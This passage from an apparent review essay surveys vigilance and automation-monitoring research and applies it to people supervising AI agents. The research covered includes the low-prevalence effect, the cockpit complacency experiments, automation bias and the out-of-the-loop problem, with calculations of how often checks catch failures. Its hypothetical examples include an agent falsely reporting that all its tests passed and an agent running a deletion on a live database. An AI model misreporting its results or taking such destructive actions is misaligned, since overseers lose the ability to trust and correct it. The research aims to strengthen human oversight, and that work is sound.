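The radiologists did take the stakes into account. Their error rates in the clinic correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.2. At 1% prevalence, that criterion is best for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, radiologists using the best criterion would have missed nearly every cancer. We can't calculate whether 80 is too low, because that is a judgement about medicine and patients, so the 30% miss rate does not by itself prove that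 the radiologists set their criterion badly.

Other experiments also suggest that people respond to the stakes, but not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets made people better at detecting them, but that prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

In Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people without medical training searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of trials, the researchers falsely told one group that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, the ability to tell mammograms with a cancer from those without. In a later experiment,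 people also missed fewer cancers after the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task. If reminding people of the stakes reduces misses, they probably give the stakes too little weight when they set their criterion for reporting a cancer without a reminder.

### When to say yes and when to stop looking

The single criterion c describes a person's final answer, but searching a crowded picture involves many smaller decisions before that. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a model with two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an object a target. The other, the quitting threshold, determines how long they search before deciding there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

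Eye-tracking studies suggest that people miss rare targets either by ending the search before they look at the target or by looking at it without recognising it. Donnelly and colleagues describe studies in which people looked at fewer objects when targets were rare and were also less likely to recognise a target they looked straight at. In a study by Peltier and Becker, where 10% of pictures contained a target, people had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses. A reviewer of an agent's code changes can fail in the same two ways, by stopping before the faulty line or by reading the line and accepting it.

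The value of c alone can't distinguish between these failures. Stopping early and looking away both lower hits and false alarms, so either can be mistaken for a rise in the criterion.

Making people take longer does not reliably reduce misses. Wolfe and his colleagues gave "speeding tickets" to searchers who answered too fast, and miss rates stayed relatively high. Searchers may have waited before starting, as Fleck and Mitroff suggest, or the extra time may not have changed how much evidence they required. The criterion can also shift the other way. When targets are very common, people miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms, as Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

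The two-threshold model fits separate pictures better than a live stream, where viewers never finish a picture or answer "absent". If quitting early causes most of the misses, rarity should matter much less in a stream. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction online in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. One group watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a particular letter. Another group searched 240 still pictures made of the same shapes, each shown for six seconds. A target was present 10% or 40% of the time.

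Rarity reduced detection by a similar amount in both tasks. On average across the two, people detected 48% of targets when targets were more common and 44% when they were rarer. In a second experiment, each person looked for two letters at once, one four times as common as the other. They detected the common letter 41% of the time and the rare one 37% of the time. Since both letters appeared during the same session, neither tiredness nor a general loss of interest can explain the difference.

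Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an activation threshold, so an object must stand out more or look more like the target before it attracts attention. People watching the moving display detected targets mostly near its upper centre, as though they kept their eyes in one place and waited for the shapes to pass. Rare targets might then drift past without attracting a closer look.

The experiment weakens the quitting explanation but does not disprove it. The effect was only about five percentage points, so a real difference between moving and still displays would have been hard to detect. The still pictures also stayed on screen for the full six seconds whatever people did, which removed most of the benefit of quitting. Because the researchers did not track eye movements, they could not rule out that people watching the moving display sometimes looked away. The results do show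 that rarity can make signals easier to miss in a continuous stream too, as Chan and Chan had found with discs that changed colour.

### What feedback does

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, usually between 2% and 5%, with one of around 50%. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations so they could average results from different tasks.

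The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval (−0.11 to 0.37) that includes zero. The shift in criterion grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten-percentage-point increase in the prevalence gap. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Feedback after every answer made the shift larger, by about one standard deviation compared with no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that "no" was correct, and each confirmation strengthens the expectation that the next answer will also be "no". Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, although all six of those comparisons came from a single publication.

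The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely cause. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the other publications did not report enough data. The feedback result comes largely from comparing different studies, so something else that varied between them might contribute to it.

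Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs in which people seldom learn whether they were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, found no support for feedback as a remedy. It also notes a practical obstacle to giving feedback, since anyone who could tell immediately whether each decision was correct would not need the human screener.

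### When people widen the category instead

Under some conditions, people become more willing to report a target as it becomes rarer. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, ranging in colour from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. As the researchers gradually made blue dots rarer, without giving feedback, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The same thing happened when threatening faces became rare among neutral ones, and when unethical research proposals became rare among acceptable ones. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, which signal detection theory would describe as a fall in the criterion.

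In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) suggest that a person who keeps answering "no" and is told they are right learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same answers could mean either that targets are rare or that the person is being too strict. Someone unsure where the category ends may correct for possible strictness by accepting more borderline cases.

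Knowing in advance that targets are rare also removes the doubt, which may be why the radiologists in the clinic missed more cancers although nobody told them after each case whether they were right. The evidence that Lyu and colleagues review suggests this pattern:

| What the person knows | What usually happens when signals become rare |
|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | They report fewer and miss more |
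| No feedback, but they know signals are rare | They report fewer and miss more |
| Neither, and the category has a vague boundary | They widen the category |
| Neither, and the boundary is somewhat clearer | Results vary, often with little change |

Their own experiment fits the first and last rows. They asked novices and medical professionals to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, without telling them how common these were. Blood cells fall between the clear-cut letters and vague colours used in other studies, because experts mostly but not always agree on how to classify them. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells as these became rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, both groups shifted little or not at all. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin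 lesions, also found the usual effect with feedback, and only a weak hint of the opposite effect without it.

People can continue to expect a problem to be rare after it becomes common. In the blood-cell experiment, some novices first worked with feedback while blast cells became rare, then without feedback on a set in which half of the cells were blast cells. Their criterion stayed high, at about 0.9, and did not fall significantly over the 120 images at that prevalence. A developer who has learned that an agent's actions are nearly always harmless might also be slow to adjust when the agent moves to riskier work.

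## Monitoring while doing other work

Most vigilance experiments give people one display to watch and nothing else to do. People who supervise AI agents usually have other work, since they delegate tasks to free time for it. Pilots were in a similar position by the late 1980s, when they had to fly the aircraft while supervising automated systems that had taken over some of their manual tasks. The best-known experiments on monitoring alongside other work simulate this situation.

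### A cockpit on one screen

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery is a computer program that presents several simplified cockpit tasks at once, each in its own window. J. R. Comstock and R. J. Arnegard developed it at NASA, and researchers still use it. Its four standard tasks are tracking, resource management, system monitoring and communications (Vogl et al., 2024). Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America extended the program so that software could take over any of the first three. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy, 1992) describes how these tasks work.

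In the tracking task, a green circle representing the aircraft keeps drifting away from the centre of its window, and the person brings it back with a joystick. In the resource task, usually called fuel management, two main tanks each lose 800 gallons a minute. The person tries to keep both at 2,500 gallons by switching eight pumps on and off. Some of the pumps occasionally fail. In the monitoring task, four gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines. Each pointer normally wavers around the middle of its scale. When an engine malfunctions, a pointer wavers around a different point, and the person has 10 seconds to press the key for that gauge before the fault clears itself.

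Before studying automation, the researchers had eight students do every combination of the three tasks by hand, in 10-minute blocks. The students caught nearly all the malfunctions when they only watched the gauges, and over 93% when they had one other task. The share fell further when they had both other tasks, although with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The effect on speed was clearer. Adding the tracking task slowed students' responses to malfunctions by about 1.5 seconds, and adding fuel management as well slowed them by another 1.7 seconds.

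Performance dropped more on some of the other tasks than on others. Students who were already tracking and managing fuel tracked just as accurately when they also had to watch the gauges. The researchers suggest that people protected the tracking task when they were busiest, although they had been told to give every task equal priority. This is possibly because neglecting the joystick has an immediate, visible effect, while neglecting a gauge usually doesn't. Similarly, a developer who stops writing a report can see that it isn't growing, but one who stops reading an agent's log may see no difference for hours.

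### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had software monitor the gauges in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part in two experiments with 30-minute sessions. The second part of *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, in which 24 adults did the tracking and fuel management by hand for four sessions while supervising the software.

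Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the software detected 14 of them in every block, a reliability of 87.5%. For others it detected nine, or 56.25%. The remaining participants had variable automation, which alternated between the two levels from block to block. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and only the gauge showed the malfunction.

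In the first 10-minute block, people with constant and variable automation did not differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions missed by the automation they caught. In each of the next 11 blocks, people with variable automation caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. Both groups had detected similar shares of malfunctions, above 70%, when doing all three tasks by hand.

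For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown. People who had worked with constant automation began to catch more malfunctions, but still fewer than those who had worked with variable automation.

The number of failures does not easily explain the gap. Under constant automation, people had either two or seven malfunctions to catch per block, and detection did not differ significantly between these conditions. The low-prevalence effect would predict a higher miss rate with only two, but the subgroups were so small that a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. People with variable automation also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so they had not simply moved effort from those tasks to the gauges. However, the 1992 report gives no false-alarm rates, so variable automation may have made people readier to press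 a key whenever a pointer moved.

The researchers attributed the gap to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant and so missing failures or noticing them late. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. Automation that changes every 10 minutes would keep disrupting that view. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured people's performance, not their beliefs about the software. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on the manual tasks because the gauges were now automated, while warning them that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Someone following those instructions would look at the gauges less often, and whether that was a mistake depends on how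 often the automation fails and how much each look interferes with the manual tasks.

Making automation less reliable to keep people alert could easily leave more malfunctions unnoticed. Software with a steady reliability of 87.5% misses 2 of 16 malfunctions, and a person who catches only 40% of those misses leaves 1.2 unnoticed on average. At a steady 56.25%, the software misses 7, and a person who catches 80% of them still leaves 1.4.

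Even the more reliable software in this experiment missed a malfunction about every five minutes. The researchers suspected that people would handle a complete breakdown just as badly after using automation that had been 99% or 100% reliable, but they did not test this. Someone supervising an agent that takes three dangerous actions in two hours would have far fewer reminders that it can fail.

### Why automation alone does not explain the misses

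In the other 1993 experiment, people had no tracking or fuel management to do. They supervised the automated gauges and nothing else. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was then very efficient, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Together with the baseline by hand, the two experiments give four situations to compare:

| Other work | Gauges | Malfunctions the person caught |
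|---|---|---|
| Tracking and fuel management | No automation | More than 70% |
| Tracking and fuel management | Variable automation | More than 80% after the first 40 minutes |
| Tracking and fuel management | Constant automation | A low share |
| None | Constant or variable automation | Nearly all |

Detection was poor only when people had both other work and automation that behaved the same way throughout. People who had only the gauges to watch did not miss many failures, even though they had the same kind of automation and, if anything, a duller job, so competing work has to be part of the cause. It cannot be the whole cause, because people with the same two manual tasks did well when they monitored the gauges without automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, likewise concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated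 task for a person's attention.

Anyone who looks at a shifted pointer can easily recognise it, so near-perfect detection by undistracted people does not mean that an undistracted developer would recognise a subtle error in code. When detection is near-perfect, a small effect of constant reliability would also not be visible in the results.

Another experiment in the second 1992 report instead removed some of the competing work. Eighteen young adults alternated between 10-minute blocks of doing all three tasks by hand and blocks in which software did one of them, while six others had no automation. When software took over the tracking or the fuel management, people responded to engine malfunctions faster. They also seemed to detect more malfunctions, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice, as people got better at doing all the tasks at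 once.

The same experiment also roughly tested how well people supervised the automation. The automated task occasionally went slightly wrong, for example when the aircraft symbol drifted before the software corrected it, and the researchers later asked people which of these deviations they had noticed. People reported 50% of the deviations in automated tracking, 40% in automated monitoring and 25% in automated fuel management. These figures depend on memory as well as attention, because the researchers deliberately did not ask after every block.

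### Moving the display and handing back the task

In the early experiments, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, which might have been why people missed failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by putting the gauges in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the two manual tasks over four 30-minute sessions. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for six of them and alternated, as in the early experiments, for the other six.

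Moving the gauges to the centre did not solve the problem. People with constant automation still monitored poorly, unlike those with variable automation. Each group had six people, so a modest improvement over the earlier experiments would have been hard to detect. A developer who puts an agent's log in the best position on the screen may similarly fail to take in what it shows.

Changing the work itself had more success. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants did the manual tasks and supervised the gauges for three 30-minute sessions. Halfway through the second session, some of them had to watch the gauges without automation for 10 minutes before the software took over again. This is adaptive task allocation, in which a task moves between person and machine as conditions change. Everyone in one group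 took the gauges back, while another group did so only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. Other participants kept the automation throughout for comparison.

All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual control, both groups with adaptive allocation detected significantly more than participants whose gauges had stayed automated. This improvement appeared after the software had resumed the task, so it wasn't simply the result of doing the work by hand.

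The experiment does not show why this worked. Taking over the gauges may have reminded people what a malfunction looked like, given them practice at responding, or made them less sure that the automation could be left alone. The reason affects how the method could be used with AI agents. If people mainly need to see some failures, a few planted tests might work as well. If they need to do the task themselves, a developer might have to write part of the code by hand from time to time, which takes much more work than watching four gauges for 10 minutes.

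Switching between manual and automated control did not seem to do harm in itself. In the 1992 experiment that alternated the two, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people took a task back after 10 minutes of automation. They cautioned that longer periods might have a different effect.

### Detecting letters while steering

The cockpit experiments compared groups in 10-minute blocks. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, looked more closely at how performance on two simultaneous tasks changes over a short session. Their two experiments had 123 participants, most or all of them university students with driving licences.

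Single letters appeared on one monitor for a quarter of a second each. Participants pressed a foot pedal for every letter except X. A larger monitor above it showed a driving simulator in which a yellow target moved from side to side. Participants used a steering wheel to follow the target with a cursor. The session with both tasks lasted about 12 minutes in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Everyone had already done a session of the same length with the letters alone.

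The blank interval after each letter was one, two or four seconds, which makes event rates of about 48, 27 and 14 a minute. The second experiment left out the middle rate and gave people extra practice at steering, because steady improvement at the steering task could have masked a decline in the first. The results for the two-task sessions were as follows:

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
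|---|---|---|
| Pressing for the right letters | Steady | Rose, then fell at the fast rate; steady at the slow rate |
| Holding back for X | Improved, then worsened at the fast and slow rates; steady at the middle rate | Improved, then levelled off |
| Sensitivity | Rose, then fell at the fast and slow rates; steady at the middle rate | Rose, then levelled off |
| Readiness to press | Steady | Fell slightly overall |
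| Speed of response | Slowed at every rate | Slowed at the slow rate; steady at the fast rate |
| Steering while pressing correctly | Kept improving at the fast rate; improved, then slipped at the others | Worsened at both rates |

As time on task increased, people became slower or steered less accurately, but they still pressed for about 98% to 99% of the letters that required it, on average. A study that measured only hits would therefore have found almost no decline.

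When letters appeared at the fast rate, people missed slightly more of them and steered less accurately from the beginning. At the slow rate, people were more accurate, but their responses became slower over the session in both experiments. Rann and Almor attribute the losses at the fast rate mainly to overload and the slowing at the slow rate to falling alertness. They also see signs that people shifted effort between the tasks according to what seemed worthwhile, so they think several of the rival theories of the decrement are partly right. They inferred these explanations from the pattern of results, as the study did not measure alertness or motivation. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute would be close to the slow rate.

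The letter task resembles answering approval prompts more than watching gauges. Participants had to press a pedal for four letters in five, much as "allow" is the right answer to nearly every prompt, and the difficulty was holding back for the exception, the letter X. While steering, they wrongly pressed for about 29% of the Xs in the first experiment and 19% in the second. But the letters vanished almost at once, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers.

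The experiments provide little evidence about how people supervise automation over a working day. They involved no automation, so participants had no record of reliable performance to make them complacent. The sessions were shorter than the roughly 20 minutes it took for a clear gap to appear between constant and variable automation in the 1993 study. Everyone also did the letter task alone before doing both tasks, so comparing the two sessions doesn't separate the effect of steering from the effects of practice and tiredness.

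### What makes a second task costly

Two tasks interfere most obviously when they need the same eyes or hands. A person can't read a log and a report at the same moment, just as Rann and Almor's participants couldn't look directly at both the letters and the yellow target. Steering with their hands and answering letters with a foot helped the participants because separate controls remove some of the conflict.

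Conflicts of this kind do not seem to explain all of the interference. In the experiment with eight students, the windows were close enough together that the students did not have to rely on peripheral vision, and they tracked with the right hand and did the other tasks with the left. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore argued that a shortage of mental capacity caused most of the interference, though they acknowledged that their experiment was not designed to settle this. The central display's failure to prevent misses in 1997 also supports this explanation. Mackworth likewise found that people detected fewer double jumps while waiting for a telephone call, which hardly occupies the eyes or hands but requires part of the mind to stay ready.

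The tasks also compete for memory. A developer who monitors an agent while writing a report has to remember the agent's instructions and past actions as well as the report's argument and the half-finished sentence. Both tasks involve words, so each is likely to displace the other from memory more than a task like steering a vehicle would. The developer can reread the instructions, but only after realising that they have forgotten them.

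Switching between tasks worsens performance even when each task is manageable alone. The person has to stop one task, recall the goal of the other and find their place in it. Rann and Almor think this explains part of the poorer steering at the fast letter rate, where people had to switch most often. However, they did not measure switching directly, and faster letters also left less time for steering between responses.

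People can also switch tasks too late to catch a fault. The engine gauges returned to normal after 10 seconds whether or not anyone had noticed the fault, so a participant who focused on the fuel tanks throughout that time could not detect it, however skilled they were at judging the gauges.

### Whether light activity helps a bored monitor

If a lack of stimulation makes people inattentive, a little extra activity ought to help. Rann and Almor recommend moderate and varied demands for people whose alertness is falling. They cite a 2014 study by Atchley and colleagues, in which a verbal task given at strategic times improved performance and brain measures of alertness during tiring drives. Their own first experiment provides weak evidence for the same idea, since accuracy was steadiest at the middle letter rate, which may have kept people occupied without rushing them. They dropped that rate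 from the second experiment, so they could not check whether the result repeated.

The cockpit experiments are less encouraging. People who only watched the gauges caught nearly all the failures over 30-minute sessions, so they had little to gain from extra activity. Adding two manual tasks, tracking and fuel management, made detection much worse when the automation was constant. Both tasks demand almost continuous attention, though, and a person who ignores them soon falls behind.

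The driving result makes sense if an activity helps when it wakes people up without taking their eyes off the main task. Talking leaves the eyes on the road, and someone who controls the timing can start a conversation when alertness is low and stop it when the driving becomes difficult. Writing a report while an agent runs, by contrast, takes the eyes off the agent and uses much of the same memory as reading its log. How absorbing the writing is also depends on the progress of the report, not on the risk of what the agent is doing. A short conversation or a simple manual chore would probably interfere less, but none of these experiments tested such activities on people supervising automation that rarely fails.

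## How often people check a system that rarely fails

A developer who is writing a report sees an agent's work only when they glance at it, and may not be able to read all of it anyway. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reading everything that Anthropic's AI, Claude, produces for engineering and research would take 424 hours a week, but a week has only 168. People monitoring agents therefore have to choose when to look.

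### The chance of looking in time

Suppose a problem stays visible for d minutes, a person looks every T minutes, and a look at a visible problem catches it with probability h. If d is shorter than T:

chance of detection ≈ h × d/T

A problem can begin at any moment between two looks, but the next look comes in time only if the problem begins in the last d minutes before it. If d is 2 and the person looks every 10 minutes (T = 10), a look comes in time for 20% of problems. If the person recognises 80% of those (h = 0.8), they catch 16% of all problems. They miss the other 84%, made up of 80% where the look comes too late and 4% where they look in time but don't recognise the problem.

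| Situation | d | T | h | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 min | 10 min | 0.8 | 16% |
| Person recognises every visible problem | 2 min | 10 min | 1 | 20% |
| Person looks twice as often | 2 min | 5 min | 0.8 | 32% |
| Agent waits for an answer | No limit | Any | 0.8 | 80% |

The value of d should include only the time in which noticing the problem still helps. If a deletion command takes five seconds to run, someone who looks every ten minutes has less than a 1% chance of stopping it, even though the command may stay in the log all day. In the simulated cockpit, where a gauge fault lasted 10 seconds, even a person who recognised every fault on sight would have had to look every 12.5 seconds to catch 80% of them.

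Checking at uneven intervals further lowers the chance of looking in time. If checks are alternately one and nine minutes apart, one comes in time for 30% of problems that last two minutes, compared with 40% if the same number of checks are five minutes apart. Checking in bursts, for example whenever the report gets boring, wastes some of the checks. Uneven checking can still work well if the person responds to clues, such as a pointer moving fast or nearing its limit, but an agent's log may contain no such clue before a dangerous command.

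If a problem lasts longer than the time between looks, the person gets more than one chance to catch it. When each look has an 80% chance of catching the problem (h = 0.8), two looks would give a 96% chance if they were independent, but they seldom are. A developer who doesn't know that a command is dangerous will probably miss it the second time too.

An approval prompt removes the timing problem because the agent waits until the person answers. Detection still depends on h, the chance that the person recognises a problem when they look. A reviewer who recognises half of the dangerous commands will catch half of them, however long each prompt stays open. Approval fatigue lowers h, since a reviewer who clicks "allow" without reading misses the problem even though the agent waited. Prompts also don't cover actions that the agent takes without asking.

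### When a look is worth the interruption

The same quantities show why people look less often at a system that rarely fails. If an agent takes three dangerous actions in two hours, each visible for two minutes, there is a 5% chance that one is visible when the person looks. With an h of 0.8, the person catches one problem for every 25 looks. If the agent instead takes one dangerous action in 100 hours, the person catches one for every 3,750 looks, or one every 625 hours when looking every ten minutes.

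If each check takes half a minute away from other work, checking is worthwhile in the first case when catching a problem saves more than 12.5 minutes on average. In the second case, it has to save about 31 hours. Recovering from an erased customer database might easily take that long, but fixing a badly formatted file would not. The best rate of checking therefore depends on how often the agent fails and how much harm a failure does, and the developer may not know either.

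Drivers make this kind of choice every few seconds when they use a touchscreen. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) built a computer model of it in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*. One part of the model drives, another searches for an item on the car's display, and a supervisor decides which of the two tasks the simulated driver looks at. While the driver looks at the display, uncertainty about the car's position grows and the expected value of the driving task falls, until looking back at the road becomes the better choice.

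The simulated driver learned when to switch by trial and error, with a penalty for every tenth of a second off the road. Lane-centring assistance, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane, made the expected value of driving fall more slowly during a glance away, so the model predicted longer glances at the display when the assistance was on. It predicted shorter glances at higher speeds.

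The researchers compared these predictions with 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use on 7,511 trips in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Real drivers showed both patterns. The model accounted for 97% of the variation in average glance length without any tuning to these data, but it had only six averages to predict (three speed ranges, with the assistance on or off). It also exaggerated the effect of the assistance, predicting glances that were slightly too long with it and too short without it.

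"Optimal" here means the best that a driver can do given human limits and a wish to finish the task on the display. Jokinen and colleagues state that it does not mean safe. The simulated driver could also learn from leaving the road repeatedly in training. Someone supervising an agent that fails once in 100 hours gets very few such lessons, so how often they end up checking may be a poor guide to how often they should.

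### The dispute over complacency

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey report that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They attribute complacency to competition for attention.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had objected to the idea of complacency itself about ten years earlier. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word blames operators for failing to detect signals. According to the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the argument is that to show someone was complacent, an investigator must prove that they looked less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define.

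In the starting case above, if ten minutes is the best interval between checks given everything else the person has to do, they will miss 84% of the problems without doing anything wrong. Missed failures alone therefore don't prove complacency.

Eye tracking can supply half of the comparison, by recording when a person looked and whether a failure was visible at the time. The other half is an estimate of the best rate, which requires the frequency, duration and cost of failures as well as the cost of leaving the other work. With both, an investigator could separate three cases:

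| What the record shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The person looked less often than the best rate | Complacency |
| The person looked at the best rate, and the failure came and went between looks | Too little time to notice it while doing both jobs |
| The person looked at the failure and did not respond | Poor recognition, or thoughts elsewhere |

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review, cites several eye-tracking studies in which people looked at the underlying information less when they used automation than when they worked by hand. This supports the attentional account, but it doesn't show that people looked too little, because each look is less useful once software handles most of the faults.

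In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best rate of checking for a flight simulation with several tasks. In their model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on the automation's reliability. The simpler calculation above can give the same result if failures are serious enough to justify frequent looks at every level of reliability. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people with other automation, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas one would expect growing complacency to make it less efficient, and Bagheri and Jamieson considered the improvement inconsistent with complacency.

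Poor monitoring need not involve a smug or careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple connected units that reproduces the main laboratory findings, including that monitoring improves when the automation's reliability varies and when the task is handed back to the person at intervals. This doesn't establish that people learn in the same way, but it suggests that "complacency" describes a pattern of performance more than a fault of character.

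Moray and Inagaki's objection seems right as a rule for judging individuals. Before blaming a developer for missing an agent's mistake, an employer would need to know how often the developer checked the agent's work and how often anyone with the same workload should have checked it. The objection is weaker against Parasuraman and Manzey's broader claim that competing work draws attention away from automation, because that can be true even when shifting attention is sensible.

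### Accepting an answer that the evidence contradicts

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output or advice even though available evidence contradicts it. Suppose an agent reports that all its tests passed, but the log shows that one failed. A developer who has the log open and still accepts the report shows automation bias, while one who never opens the log because the agent is usually right may be complacent.

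Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by approving a command because the agent calls it safe. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Omission errors closely resemble the missed failures that researchers attribute to complacency, and writers sometimes use "complacency" for both. Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping. They consider attention central to both, since a person may have contradictory evidence in view without taking it in.

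In the calculation, complacency mainly lengthens T, while automation bias mainly lowers h. Reminding the developer to open the log more often would therefore help with complacency, but it might do nothing for a developer who reads the log and believes the agent anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who sees the same confidently worded summary may therefore add less protection than hoped.

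### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who has not done the work also knows less about it. Such a person has difficulty judging what an automated system is doing and taking over from it, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In their review, Gouraud and colleagues use Endsley and Kiris's definition of the problem as a loss of situation awareness at one or more of three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next.

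In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to check that the machine is working properly, even though the designers installed it because it does the job better than the operator. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong. This requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator has lost skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

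Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or takes more into account, the person can't check in real time that each decision is correct, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This applies closely to AI agents. More than 40 years later, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that employers still assign monitoring tasks based on assumptions the evidence doesn't support.

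Experiments have found the losses that Bainbridge described. Gouraud and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. In another study they cite, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Carmody and Gluckman found that more automation greatly reduced understanding in complex tasks.

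A developer may be writing a report when an agent stops at its fortieth step and asks to delete a database. The command is harmless if the database is a temporary copy, but disastrous if the agent switched to the live one at step 12. A developer who had done the first 39 steps by hand would know which database it was, but one who was writing a report has to check the log, which takes time.

The longer a person has been out of the loop, the less they understand of what they see when they look, so h falls as T grows. Being out of the loop also leaves them less time to act, because they must first work out what is wrong. If a problem is visible for two minutes but the person needs one minute to understand it and stop the agent, only a look in the first minute helps. In the starting case, the chance of preventing the harm then falls from 16% to 8%.

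### Looking without paying attention

People can also look at the screen while thinking about something else. If reliable automation encourages this, it should happen less when people distrust the system. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this on 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The volunteers supervised an autopilot as it steered a drone around obstacles on a radar screen, in two sessions of about 50 minutes each on separate days.

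The drone met 67 clusters of obstacles per session. The autopilot turned the wrong way and risked a collision 5 times in one session and 27 times in the other. The volunteers clicked one button to acknowledge each of the autopilot's manoeuvres and another to change altitude when there was a risk of collision. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire on what they had just been thinking about, how much they trusted the system and how demanding they found the task.

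The share of answers reporting thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability made no significant difference to this share, although participants trusted it less when it erred more often (an average of 2.9 out of 5 with 27 errors, against 3.8 with 5 errors). Knowing that the autopilot often failed evidently didn't keep people's minds on it. But with only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers note that the participants were novices and that complacency may take longer than one session to develop.

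When their minds were on something else, the volunteers rated the task as less demanding, their pupils were slightly smaller and they blinked more. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were taking in less from the screen. It did not obviously stop them from catching failures. They caught an average of 4.6 of the 5 errors in one session and 23.4 of the 27 in the other. (The paper's text attaches these averages to the wrong sessions, as nobody could have caught 23 errors out of 5.)

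The volunteers had help that someone reading a log would lack. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, the volunteers had 15 seconds to respond, and acknowledging manoeuvres gave them something to do roughly every 20 seconds. Some questionnaires came soon after an action, but none of those followed a missed collision, so the experiment can't show whether mind wandering causes people to miss failures.

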